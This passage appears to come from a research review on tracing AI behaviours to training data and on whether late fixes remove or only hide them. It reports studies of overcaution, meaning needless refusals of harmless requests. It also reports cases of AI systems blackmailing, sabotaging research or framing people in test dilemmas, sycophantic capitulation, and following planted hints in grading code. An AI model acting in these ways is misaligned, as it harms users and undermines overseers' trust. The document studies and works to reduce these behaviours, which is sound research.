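The scores that take less compute can fail when the training examples look nothing like the behaviour they cause. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on four datasets in which half the responses were deliberately bad, such as dangerous medical advice or wrong arithmetic. The probe score sometimes failed to identify the wrong arithmetic as a cause of malicious answers. For sycophancy in Qwen2.5 7B, however, filtering with either the difference score or the full method worked better than filtering with ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

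A third approach compares changes in activations. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, used it to study what a model had learned during DPO:

$$b = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[a(x_k, y_k^{\text{DPO}}) - a(x_k, y_k^{\text{SFT}})\big], \qquad d_i = a(x_i, y_{c,i}) - a(x_i, y_{r,i}), \qquad s_i = \cos(b, d_i)$$

The vector b is the average difference in activations between the DPO and SFT checkpoints' replies to K prompts that show the behaviour. The vector dᵢ is the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected responses in training pair i. All the activations come from the SFT checkpoint. DPO pushes a model from rejected responses towards chosen ones, so a pair with a high score probably pushed the model in the direction it moved. The score doesn't estimate what would happen without that pair.

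SFT data has no rejected responses, so researchers can instead compare how the model's activations changed on a training example with how they changed on prompts that bring out the behaviour. They can also have a language model read and rate each example, without using activations.

### Scores that nobody tested by retraining

To test attribution scores, researchers can remove the top-ranked examples, retrain, and compare the result with that of removing the same number at random. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) did not run this test. They trained four models with up to 7 billion weights on hh-rlhf, first with SFT and then with either DPO or reinforcement learning. After training, the models agreed with more than 80% of stereotyped statements, up from less than 40%, and their accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25%, with SFT causing most of both changes.

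Li and colleagues then estimated each example's influence, using the loss function of each training stage. For reinforcement learning, which has no fixed set of example responses, they used the loss of the reward model. The scores measured how far each example pushed the model from its earlier answers towards its later ones. They treat the match between these scores and the benchmark results as support for the method, but this support is weak. The training data produced the later answers, so one would expect its average push to be towards them.

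Li and colleagues suggest that sycophancy explains the increased agreement with stereotypes. A simpler explanation is that the models learned to say "yes" more often. That would also explain why their scores improved on another test, which asked whether an action was immoral and where the right answer was always "yes".

### Filtering works on a planted dataset but not on OLMo 3

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Rosser and Lee, 2026) first tested attribution methods on a dataset where the cause of the harmful behaviour was known. The dataset mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on such advice can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers used each method to select 6,000 examples to remove, then retrained the model.

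| Method of choosing examples | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |
| Known source of each example | 6,000 | 0.0% |

All the methods beat random removal, and the judge did as well as perfect knowledge of which examples were bad. Activation differences found fewer bad examples than influence functions did, but removing the examples they picked reduced misalignment much more. The number of bad examples removed therefore doesn't fully explain the results, and some bad examples must have had more effect than others.

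The researchers then used the same methods on the SFT stage of OLMo 3 7B Think. They fine-tuned the mid-trained base model on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the SFT data, and looked for behaviours that had become more common. These included presenting both sides of an issue, telling distressed users that their feelings are valid, using bold text and refusing requests. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples with the highest scores and retrained. Whichever method they used, this generally reduced the behaviour no more than removing the same number of examples at random, with refusal the main exception.

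Training on only the coding examples, or only the reasoning examples, also brought out most of the broad behaviours. Coding problems contain no distressed users, so the model can't have learned to validate feelings by copying examples of it from that data. Refusal was again the exception. When Rosser and Lee added to the coding data the examples ranked highest for refusal, the model began refusing again, which is good evidence that those examples taught it to refuse.

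Rosser and Lee suggest that SFT moves the model into an assistant role it had already learned, and that most of the behaviours are part of that role. To test this, they took responses from the released SFT model, cut them off just before a behaviour appeared, and had the mid-trained model continue them. For most behaviours, the mid-trained model continued in much the same way as the SFT model. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, which the model seems to have learned during SFT.

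Validating feelings is the closest of these behaviours to social sycophancy, although comforting a distressed user is often appropriate. If SFT taught the model to do this but filtering couldn't remove the behaviour, a role learned earlier isn't the whole explanation. The model may have learned to validate feelings from many examples, including ones that express warmth without mentioning feelings.

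The experiment was much smaller than OLMo 3's real SFT stage. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and left the model's original weights fixed. On a test of whether a model acts like an assistant, the adapted model scored above zero 49% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the mid-trained model and 98% for the released SFT model. Full training on all the data might teach the model some behaviours that the adapter only brought out.

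Mid-training also complicates the result, because OLMo 3 saw many SFT-style examples during it, and filtering the SFT data can't remove what the model learned from them. Rosser and Lee therefore repeated parts of the study on the checkpoint from before mid-training. After four times as much fine-tuning, it showed mostly the same behaviours. But the gap between training on one narrow subject and training on the full mix was larger than it had been with the mid-trained checkpoint, which suggests that mid-training helps narrow data bring out a complete assistant.

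Removing the bold markers from training documents did not reduce how often the model used bold text, but this result needs more checking. In a quick replication, a reader of the post found that removing them from the right part of the data did reduce the model's use of bold.

### Replacing Gemini's teacher

Two 2026 posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team look at SFT in commercial models. In one, the team fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Google's SFT data, then compared them with the production models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two versions of each model scored similarly on tests of unsafe answers, cheating on programming tasks and decisions in ethical dilemmas.

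The tests also covered overrefusal, so this is evidence that pretraining and SFT largely set Gemini's rate of needless refusals. The benchmark descriptions don't mention sycophancy or hallucination. The team warns against applying the result to other model families, and it doesn't hold for OLMo 3 Instruct, which refused far fewer harmless prompts after DPO than after SFT. Reinforcement learning could also affect Gemini indirectly if the models that wrote the SFT responses had been trained with it.

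The other Google DeepMind post asks why filtering SFT data works so poorly. It covers three traits of Gemini 3 Flash, none of which is one of the three failures:

- expressing negative emotion when a user repeatedly says it is wrong,
- doubting that the year is 2026,
- resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data, changing only which model had written the responses. With responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the fine-tuned model doubted the date and resorted to blackmail. With OLMo 3's original responses, both traits largely disappeared. Responses from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 gave similar results to OLMo's. Negative emotion depended less on which model had written the responses, and it fell whenever the researchers used OLMo's prompts instead of Google's.

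They then changed the teacher for only some of the prompts. For 734 prompts, one of the responses mentioned a date. The student became confused about the date when they trained it on Gemini's responses to these prompts and OLMo's responses to the rest, but not when they swapped the teachers. However, when they dropped the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's responses to the others, the student was still confused about the date. The same happened with blackmail and 540 prompts that involved role-play.

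A replacement response shows the model what to do in the same situation, whereas dropping the prompt means its behaviour there depends on the other examples. If those examples come from the same teacher, they may contain milder forms of the trait or suggest the kind of assistant that would have it. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. They are evidence against subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through unrelated data between models that started from the same weights, because the teacher and student here started from different weights.

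This fits Blank and colleagues' finding that the choice of teachers can determine whether DPO raises or lowers capitulation, even though removing the highest-ranked pairs had no effect. Nobody has tried Google DeepMind's partial replacements on sycophancy. One could, for example, replace only the responses to users who state an opinion and compare the results with those from dropping those prompts.

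### Preference pairs with the wrong label

Filtering preference data can work very well. Xiao and Aranguri found that OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests after DPO that it had refused after SFT. They used 150 prompts to calculate the activation change, ranked all 378,000 preference pairs against it, and repeated the DPO stage with the top 30,000 pairs either removed or swapped, so that the rejected response became the chosen one. On 120 separate prompts, removing the pairs cut harmful responses by 63%. Swapping them cut harmful responses by 78% but slightly lowered the model's score on school mathematics.

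Activation differences worked better at this scale than a language-model judge or a gradient-based method, although the other two did better when the researchers removed the fewest pairs. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with activation differences, $320 with the gradient-based method and $500 with the judge. The responses in the data came from 20 models, and removing those from the four most problematic models cut the behaviour by 84%.

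Ranking the pairs made the cause easy to recognise. In the top pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. These pairs taught almost exactly the behaviour the researchers wanted to remove. The dataset also contained pairs in which the refusal was chosen, so removing the pairs that favoured compliance probably left a signal in favour of refusing. SFT data has no such opposing examples unless developers add them.

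Filtering did not increase overrefusal on XSTest, but some pairs at the bottom of the ranking seem likely to teach it. In one, the chosen response was a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. Xiao and Aranguri did not try removing these pairs, which would test whether the method can also reduce needless refusals.

### Invented links and flattery about physics

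Researchers can also use preference data to predict, before training, how a model's responses will change. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, did this with the OLMo 3 preference data and a version of Llama 3.1 8B they had fine-tuned on OLMo 3's SFT data. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features, grouped features that tended to occur together, and measured which groups were more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. They then ran DPO and checked whether the model's own responses had changed in the same way.

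The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed overall, and 58% of the variation in how much they changed on particular kinds of prompts. This shows that the data can help predict what DPO will teach, but not that removing a few examples would stop the model from learning it.

When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the model gave many more web links after DPO. The researchers checked these links by hand and found that nearly all were invented. When users asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics, the SFT model answered neutrally, but the DPO model praised the user. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, notes that sycophancy had hardly changed on general tests, so a developer using only those tests would have missed this flattery.

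Finding these behaviours was easier than removing them. The researchers tried several methods, including filtering and lowering the reward when the model expressed an unwanted trait. The best method only partly reduced the invented links, and its average reduction in flattery was not statistically significant. Each kind of prompt often made up only about 0.1% of the data, and the researchers suspect that the model kept learning the same habits from related behaviour elsewhere.

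General sycophancy was even harder to reduce, because the model already scored high on it after SFT. A stronger penalty during DPO brought it back to roughly the SFT level, but increasing the penalty further lowered the model's accuracy without making it less sycophantic. Bhalla and colleagues found few other clearly sycophantic examples in the preference data. If the model was already sycophantic before DPO, filtering the preference data can only keep it from becoming more so.

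### Refusals that affect unrelated requests

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced refusals to individual SFT examples in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. They started with a simple formula that predicts the model's tendency to refuse from 75 features of its activations:

$$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^{\top} Y$$

Each row of X contains the feature strengths for one test prompt, and Y contains the log-probabilities that the model starts its replies with "I can't". W contains one coefficient per feature, I is the identity matrix, and λ limits the size of the coefficients. The researchers took one training step on an example, measured how X and Y changed, and calculated the resulting change in W. This change shows approximately which features the example teaches the model to associate with refusal.

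One training example, a refusal to write a story about killing a warthog, strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as one would expect, but also the link between requests about religious and ethnic groups and refusal. Another example, a refusal to answer a sexual question, most strongly affected a feature for ordinary, harmless questions. Such effects could help explain why models trained on refusals also refuse harmless requests, much as the research on refusal triggers suggests.

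The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 answers to harmless ones, with and without the examples that seemed to teach the wrong lesson. The published precision and recall imply these numbers of refusals, out of 100 prompts of each kind.

| Training data | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74 | 4 |
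| All 200 examples | 97 | 38 |
| After automatic removal | 96 | 36 |
| After removal with human review | 96 | 28 |

Removing examples with human review avoided 10 of the 38 needless refusals with almost no loss of warranted ones, while automatic removal made little difference. But Habibi and colleagues did not compare this with random removal, and the training sets differed in size and in their balance of refusals and answers, so some of the gain may come from training on fewer refusals. The formula is also a crude summary of the model, since it predicted whether the model would refuse with 69.6% accuracy, and always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 68.0%.

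### When filtering should work

Whether filtering the training data prevents a behaviour depends more on how many of the examples that teach it remain than on how many there were originally. Suppose 50,000 examples teach a behaviour, but any 1,000 of them are enough. A filter that removes 90% of them leaves 5,000, so the model still learns the behaviour. If only 1,000 examples teach it and the model needs most of them, the same filter leaves 100 and should largely prevent the behaviour.

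Influence functions are also less useful in the first case. Removing any one of the 50,000 examples changes almost nothing, so their true influences are all near zero and small estimation errors can determine their ranking. Google DeepMind makes a similar point about attribution methods that simulate removing a small amount of data.

The examples also have to be recognisable. A judge could easily spot the reckless financial advice and the preference pairs that rewarded harmful compliance. Refusals are easy to find because they tend to use the same few phrases, but the ones that cause overrefusal are harder to identify, since even a reasonable refusal can teach a model to avoid a harmless word. Removing every refusal would make the model less safe.

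Hallucination poses a different problem, because an example's text doesn't show whether it will teach the model to guess. A correct biography may be harmless for a model that knows the person but harmful for one that doesn't. A judge that only checks whether the biography is true would keep it in both cases. So Becker and colleagues had to test the base model's knowledge of each claim before building their training sets.

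## Do late fixes remove a behaviour or only cover it?

Developers who can't filter out the cause of a behaviour usually train the model against it afterwards. If the model then scores better on a test, it may have lost the tendency, or it may only have learned not to show it on prompts like those in the test. The difference matters because a hidden tendency could return when people train the model further after its release, as they often do, or when users write prompts that no test includes.

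### Four tests of depth

Four questions help to tell a deep fix from a shallow one:

- *Does the fix hold in formats that the training didn't include?* A model that has learned to ignore the user's opinion on exam questions may still flatter a user who shows it a poem.
- *How fast does further training undo it?* If a few training steps bring the behaviour back, the model probably kept most of what it needed to produce it.
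- *Does the internal tendency remain?* Researchers can check whether activations that accompanied the behaviour before the fix are still there afterwards.
- *Does another failure get worse?* For example, a fix for capitulation may make the model ignore valid corrections.

The second question needs a control, because models pick up some behaviours quickly anyway. Let T_repaired be the number of training steps until the behaviour returns in the repaired model, and T_new the number until it appears in a similar model that never had it:

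$$\text{relearning advantage} = \frac{T_{\text{new}}}{T_{\text{repaired}}}$$

A value near 1 suggests that little of the behaviour was left, while a value of 10 suggests that much of it was.

Whether a removed behaviour returns also depends on the kind of further training. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a memorised secret out of a small test model. A classifier could still detect the secret perfectly in the edited model's activations, and one step of training on the secret restored it. The unedited model took two steps to reach the same threshold, so a difference of a step or two means little. But 50 steps of training on related text without the secret did not bring it back. The same edit can therefore look shallow when someone tries to reverse it and durable when someone trains the model for another purpose.

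Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a sycophancy direction even in base models, so finding one in a repaired model doesn't show that the fix only covered the behaviour. A test of the fix should compare the repaired model's internals with those of a model that never had the problem.

### Sycophancy fixes on new tests

The best-known late fix for sycophancy is the synthetic data that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023. They attached invented user opinions to questions and fine-tuned the model to give the same answer whatever the user thought.

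Wei and colleagues' approach to reducing sycophancy is still common. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods they tried followed Wei and colleagues, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents tried to improve scores on several tests at once, covering wrong suggestions, feedback on users' work and the Reddit posts from ELEPHANT. The researchers then used a test the agents had never seen, in which users rely on a false premise and push back over several turns.

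The best method beat the untrained model on the unseen test, and it also worked on a larger model. This is good evidence that a late fix can carry over to new formats. This transfer seems to depend on varied training targets, because targeting only one test did not produce a fix that generalised. The gain was also partial, with agents closing only 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect sycophancy score in two runs used as comparisons for other experiments.

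Better scores on the original tests did not always mean a deeper fix. When Chen and colleagues made the agents search for more novel methods, the winning method did at least as well on those tests. But the resulting model did worse on sycophancy in an audit where another model held open-ended conversations with it.

The fixes may also have made the model worse at following precise instructions. For all ten failures, the best method lowered the model's score on this skill. The drops were within the margin of error, but the test could not have detected a loss smaller than about 11 points. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

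Other researchers have tried to change only the parts of a model that seem responsible. Supervised pinpoint tuning, as described in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), measures how much each attention head affects the sycophantic answer and then trains only the heads that matter. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) trained just a few neurons in Gemma 2 models, chosen with a classifier that detected sycophancy with about 80% accuracy. Such precise changes may not go deeper or do less harm. *A Few Bad Neurons* reports that it was easy to train the neurons too much, which made the model forget other things, and it did not cover conversations with several turns, where capitulation happens.

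The training method may matter more than the number of weights it changes. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on reasoning reduced sycophancy much more than methods based on supervised fine-tuning. Unguided step-by-step reasoning often made sycophancy worse. These results don't show how long the reduction would last.

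### Five steps against fifty

In a small experiment described in *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic*, a blogger fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 3,236 flattering answers to factual questions, then used DPO to train it to prefer honest answers. The fine-tuning raised the rate at which the model dropped correct answers when challenged from 26% to 60%, and DPO brought it back to 26%. The blogger then trained both the repaired model and the original on the flattering answers. A wrong suggestion from the user affected the repaired model more after 5 steps of this training than it affected the original after 50.

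This would be a relearning advantage of more than 10, but the comparison isn't fair because only the repaired model had already been trained on these answers, first as examples to imitate and then as the rejected responses in DPO. Some of the difference could come from memorised examples rather than a surviving tendency to agree with users. Training both models on new flattering answers about different subjects would help separate these explanations.

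The evidence from inside the model is even weaker. A classifier trained on the sycophantic model's activations scored 0.677 on the repaired model and 0.611 on the original, where 0.5 means guessing. A later post, *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace*, reported a new analysis that gave 0.784 for the same repaired model. That change of 0.107 is larger than the 0.066 difference between the repaired and original models that the first post relied on.

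The later post compared several repairs and found that the internal trace did not predict how sycophantic the model was. After IPO, a relative of DPO, the trace was gone, but the model was slightly more sycophantic overall than after DPO. The model behaved best after reinforcement learning, dropping only 8% of its correct answers, although a weak trace remained. The post concluded that asking whether a fix suppresses or removes sycophancy may be the wrong question.

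After reinforcement learning, the model also hedged in 18.4% of its answers, more than any other version. Its accuracy without pressure was 53.1%, compared with 61.6% for the original model. The author describes this lower accuracy as a drawback of the repair, but the flattery training had already reduced accuracy to 48.5%. Reinforcement learning recovered part of that loss, though less than DPO did.

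These posts describe one person's work on one model, which the author had deliberately made sycophantic. They are a good reason to run relearning tests on ordinary assistants, but they can't show that DPO usually leaves sycophancy in place.

### Larger relearning experiments

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared several repairs more carefully in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They first trained two models, Qwen3 4B and GPT-OSS 20B, to follow misleading hints on exam questions. One type of hint was a claim that a senior researcher at MIT had given a certain answer, and following it is close to deference. The others were planted in grading code, metadata or system notes.

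The researchers then tried to remove the habit with 1,000 questions that contained hints. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model to imitate sound reasoning that led to the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the model earned 1 point for the right answer and lost 1 for the one planted in the hint. Unlearning instead trained the model to give the bad training examples lower probability.

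A method called PEARL gives the model practice in recovering from a mistake. It takes responses in which the model followed the hint, cuts them off at random points, and has the model continue from there. The reward depends on whether the continuation reaches the right answer, and training changes only the probability of the continuation. The model might rarely get this practice during ordinary reinforcement learning, because it might rarely start down the wrong path by itself.

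The table shows percentages. Among the questions the model answered correctly without a hint, "Follows hint" is the share on which it switched to the planted answer when it saw the hint.

| Version | GPT-OSS 20B, follows hint | Qwen3 4B, follows hint | Qwen3 4B, correct without hint | Qwen3 4B, correct with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1 | 19.8 | 53.8 | 42.9 |
| Trained to follow hints | 70.3 | 71.9 | 46.8 | 9.7 |
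| SFT | 5.9 | 3.9 | 47.4 | 45.6 |
| Unlearning | 44.7 | 0.6 | 39.5 | 0.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6 | 74.8 | 25.1 | 1.3 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 7.2 | 1.3 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 1.6 | 49.7 | 48.1 |

Unlearning gave Qwen3 the lowest rate of following hints, but the model answered fewer than 1% of the questions with hints correctly. It had stopped giving the hinted answer but had not gone back to solving the problem. SFT and PEARL, by contrast, made both models less likely to follow hints than they were originally, so a late fix can do more than undo recent damage.

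Reinforcement learning alone failed on Qwen3, probably because the model followed the hint so often that all its attempts at a question earned the same reward, leaving it nothing to learn from. A short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand largely solved the problem, though accuracy without hints fell.

He and colleagues then trained the repaired models further, either on more examples of following hints or on 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples. The habit often returned easily in models repaired with SFT. PEARL's repairs held up best in most settings, but SFT's held up better in Qwen3 when the further training included many examples of following hints. PEARL's advantage was clearest in models that gave harmful answers to all sorts of questions after training on insecure code. No particular cue triggers this behaviour, so the researchers could not write SFT examples that targeted it directly.

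The history of a behaviour also affects how quickly it returns after a repair. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on harmful data for different lengths of time, repaired them, and then trained them on harmful data again. This last stage started from checkpoints with similar alignment scores, but the models with the longest first exposure changed fastest. A model that had become broadly misaligned could return to that state within a few steps.

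A fix may remove a behaviour more fully if training continues after the behaviour has disappeared. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studied a network that had learned artificial rules for generating sequences. Fine-tuning on sequences that lacked some of the rules quickly stopped the network from using those rules. At first, it could relearn most of them much faster than an untrained network could learn them, but this advantage disappeared after much longer fine-tuning. The simplest rules were an exception and took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch.

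If assistants behave similarly, developers who stop training as soon as the score levels off may leave the behaviour easy to restore. But a network trained on artificial rules is very different from an assistant, and training much longer on a narrow fix could damage other abilities.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

For refusal, researchers have also measured depth by how far into a response the effect of safety training extends. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by Qi and colleagues, found that standard safety training mainly changes the first few tokens. The model learns to begin with a refusal, but it may well continue a harmful response that has already begun.

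A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let δ_t be how much safety training lowers the log-probability of token t in a harmful response. If the first k tokens are already in place, the remaining protection is:

$$D_k = \sum_{t>k} \delta_t$$

Suppose the log-probability of a full response falls by 10 nats, which makes the response about 22,000 times less likely. If the whole reduction falls on the first three tokens, none of it remains once those tokens are in place. If it is spread evenly over 100 tokens, 9.7 nats remain after the first three.

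Later training methods can spread the effect further. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a staged version, using 200 unsafe responses. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 with ordinary DPO to 9.0 with the staged version. The model also became more resistant when someone supplied the beginning of a harmful response.

It is less clear whether SFT on interrupted responses has the same benefit. He et al. adapted a method from Qi et al., cutting off responses that followed a hint and training the model to continue with a correction. The resulting models followed hints slightly more often than models given ordinary SFT (8.4% against 5.9% for GPT-OSS, and 4.7% against 3.9% for Qwen3). PEARL also starts from interrupted responses but did better with both models, so a model may benefit more from practising its own recoveries than from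 imitating written ones.

A model that continues a harmful response may still have an internal signal that the response is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn into the middle of responses and examined the activations at that marker. The further the response had gone, the more easily a classifier could use them to tell harmful text from harmless text. The activations for the response's own words gave a much weaker signal. This is the reverse of hidden sycophancy, because the internal tendency that doesn't reach the output is a useful one.

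Deeper safety training makes a model less likely to continue a harmful response, but it might not reduce overrefusal, in which the model never begins a harmless one. The two problems may still share a cause. In Kim and Kim's experiments, stock refusals made a model almost certain of its first token, and a model that decides so early has less opportunity to consider what the user is really asking.

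### Fixes for hallucination on new topics

Training a model on facts about chemists will not teach it footballers' birth dates. But training it to abstain on questions about unfamiliar chemists could also make it abstain on questions about unfamiliar footballers, because Ferrando and colleagues found internal features that marked unfamiliar names in every category they tested.

There is some evidence that late fixes carry over to questions not used in training. One of the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied was answering confidently without signalling uncertainty. The agents trained OLMo 3 7B to do better on three sets of tests, including AbstentionBench, and the best method also improved its results on science questions that the agents had not used. Shi and colleagues used mathematics problems to teach abstention, which also carried over to factual questions, but they did not test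 factual questions that the model could answer.

Such a test is essential because some training makes models abstain on almost everything. A model that has learned when to abstain should do so on unfamiliar people and still answer questions about familiar ones, including on topics outside its training. It should keep doing this after further SFT on ordinary answers. This last condition is doubtful, because Becker and colleagues found that confident answers with unfamiliar facts largely cancelled the effect of the refusals in their training data.

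Chen and colleagues also report less hallucination, by which they mean claims that a supplied text doesn't support. Staying close to a text in the prompt is a different task from knowing when to answer from memory, so we can infer little from this result about invented birthdays.

### Training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison between narrow and broad fixes, though for a different kind of behaviour. It studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such a harmful option 22% of the time.

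The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions to think about ethics, and removed the instructions before training. Training on these responses, which discussed why the harmful option was wrong instead of just ignoring it, lowered the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

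Training directly on such dilemmas improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit, so a good score no longer meant that the model would behave well elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never chose blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Another dataset, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, worked better. Three million tokens of it improved the test score about as much as 85 million tokens of the artificial dilemmas, and the model also did best in the audit. The change of setting was not enough by itself. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out the last step of making the data, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

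Kutasov and colleagues conclude that examples of good behaviour are often not enough without the reasons for it. Their experiments did not cover sycophancy, hallucination or overrefusal, and most used only two of Anthropic's models. But the conclusion fits the evidence on overrefusal, where training on responses that gave reasons led to fewer needless refusals than training on stock refusals. A similar test for sycophancy could compare training on answers that only keep to the facts with training on answers that also explain why agreeing would mislead the user.

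Success with one dataset doesn't mean alignment training now generalises reliably. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than an experimental result, but it is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who reported one fix that stayed narrow and one that generalised more widely.

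### Do earlier interventions last?

A developer could also try to prevent a behaviour before the model becomes an assistant. In 2023, researchers proposed using human preferences in pretraining, and work on safety during pretraining followed in 2025. More recently, researchers have trained models on documents that describe how an AI should behave, hoping that later training will build on them.

Some of these effects survive later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained models on different amounts of text about well-behaved AI systems, then gave them identical post-training. The model trained on extra text of this kind ended with a misalignment rate of 9%, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* found a comparable effect on refusals of harmful requests.

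Early documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different sets of values, then fine-tuned them on identical examples. The models adopted different values. This makes sense if several motives could explain the examples and the documents make one more plausible.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with a large set of documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about AI systems behaving well. The benefit of the documents about Anthropic's principles lasted through reinforcement learning, but this training targeted harmlessness, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents.

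In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when later training opposes earlier training, using models that had to choose ships for trading runs. They first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice.

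When the two motives later conflicted, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when 164 of the examples, or 2%, instead favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. The early training had used 190 million tokens, but that volume was not enough to make its effect last. The model retained its knowledge of the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its principles would have missed the change.

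The early documents were also of limited help with rules that the later examples didn't demonstrate. They raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The benefit shrank when the researchers replaced demonstrations of these rules in the documents with descriptions, so some of it had come from those demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect even without conflicting examples. In a Gemma 4 model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when followed by SFT, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Models that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter and then chose profit. The knowledge from an early intervention can therefore remain even when it loses its influence on behaviour.

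The timing within early training may also matter, though the evidence is limited. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) added documents about compassion to Llama 3.1 8B after its main pretraining. It cites earlier work in which such data was somewhat less effective near the end of training.

Baines and colleagues used a fictional task, and their instruction training was much shorter than a commercial developer's, so the 2% figure may not apply elsewhere. Still, the result suggests a risk for sycophancy. A developer could teach a base model to stick to correct answers and then train it on preference pairs like those that raised capitulation in OLMo 3. It is an open question whether the model would still stick to correct answers afterwards.
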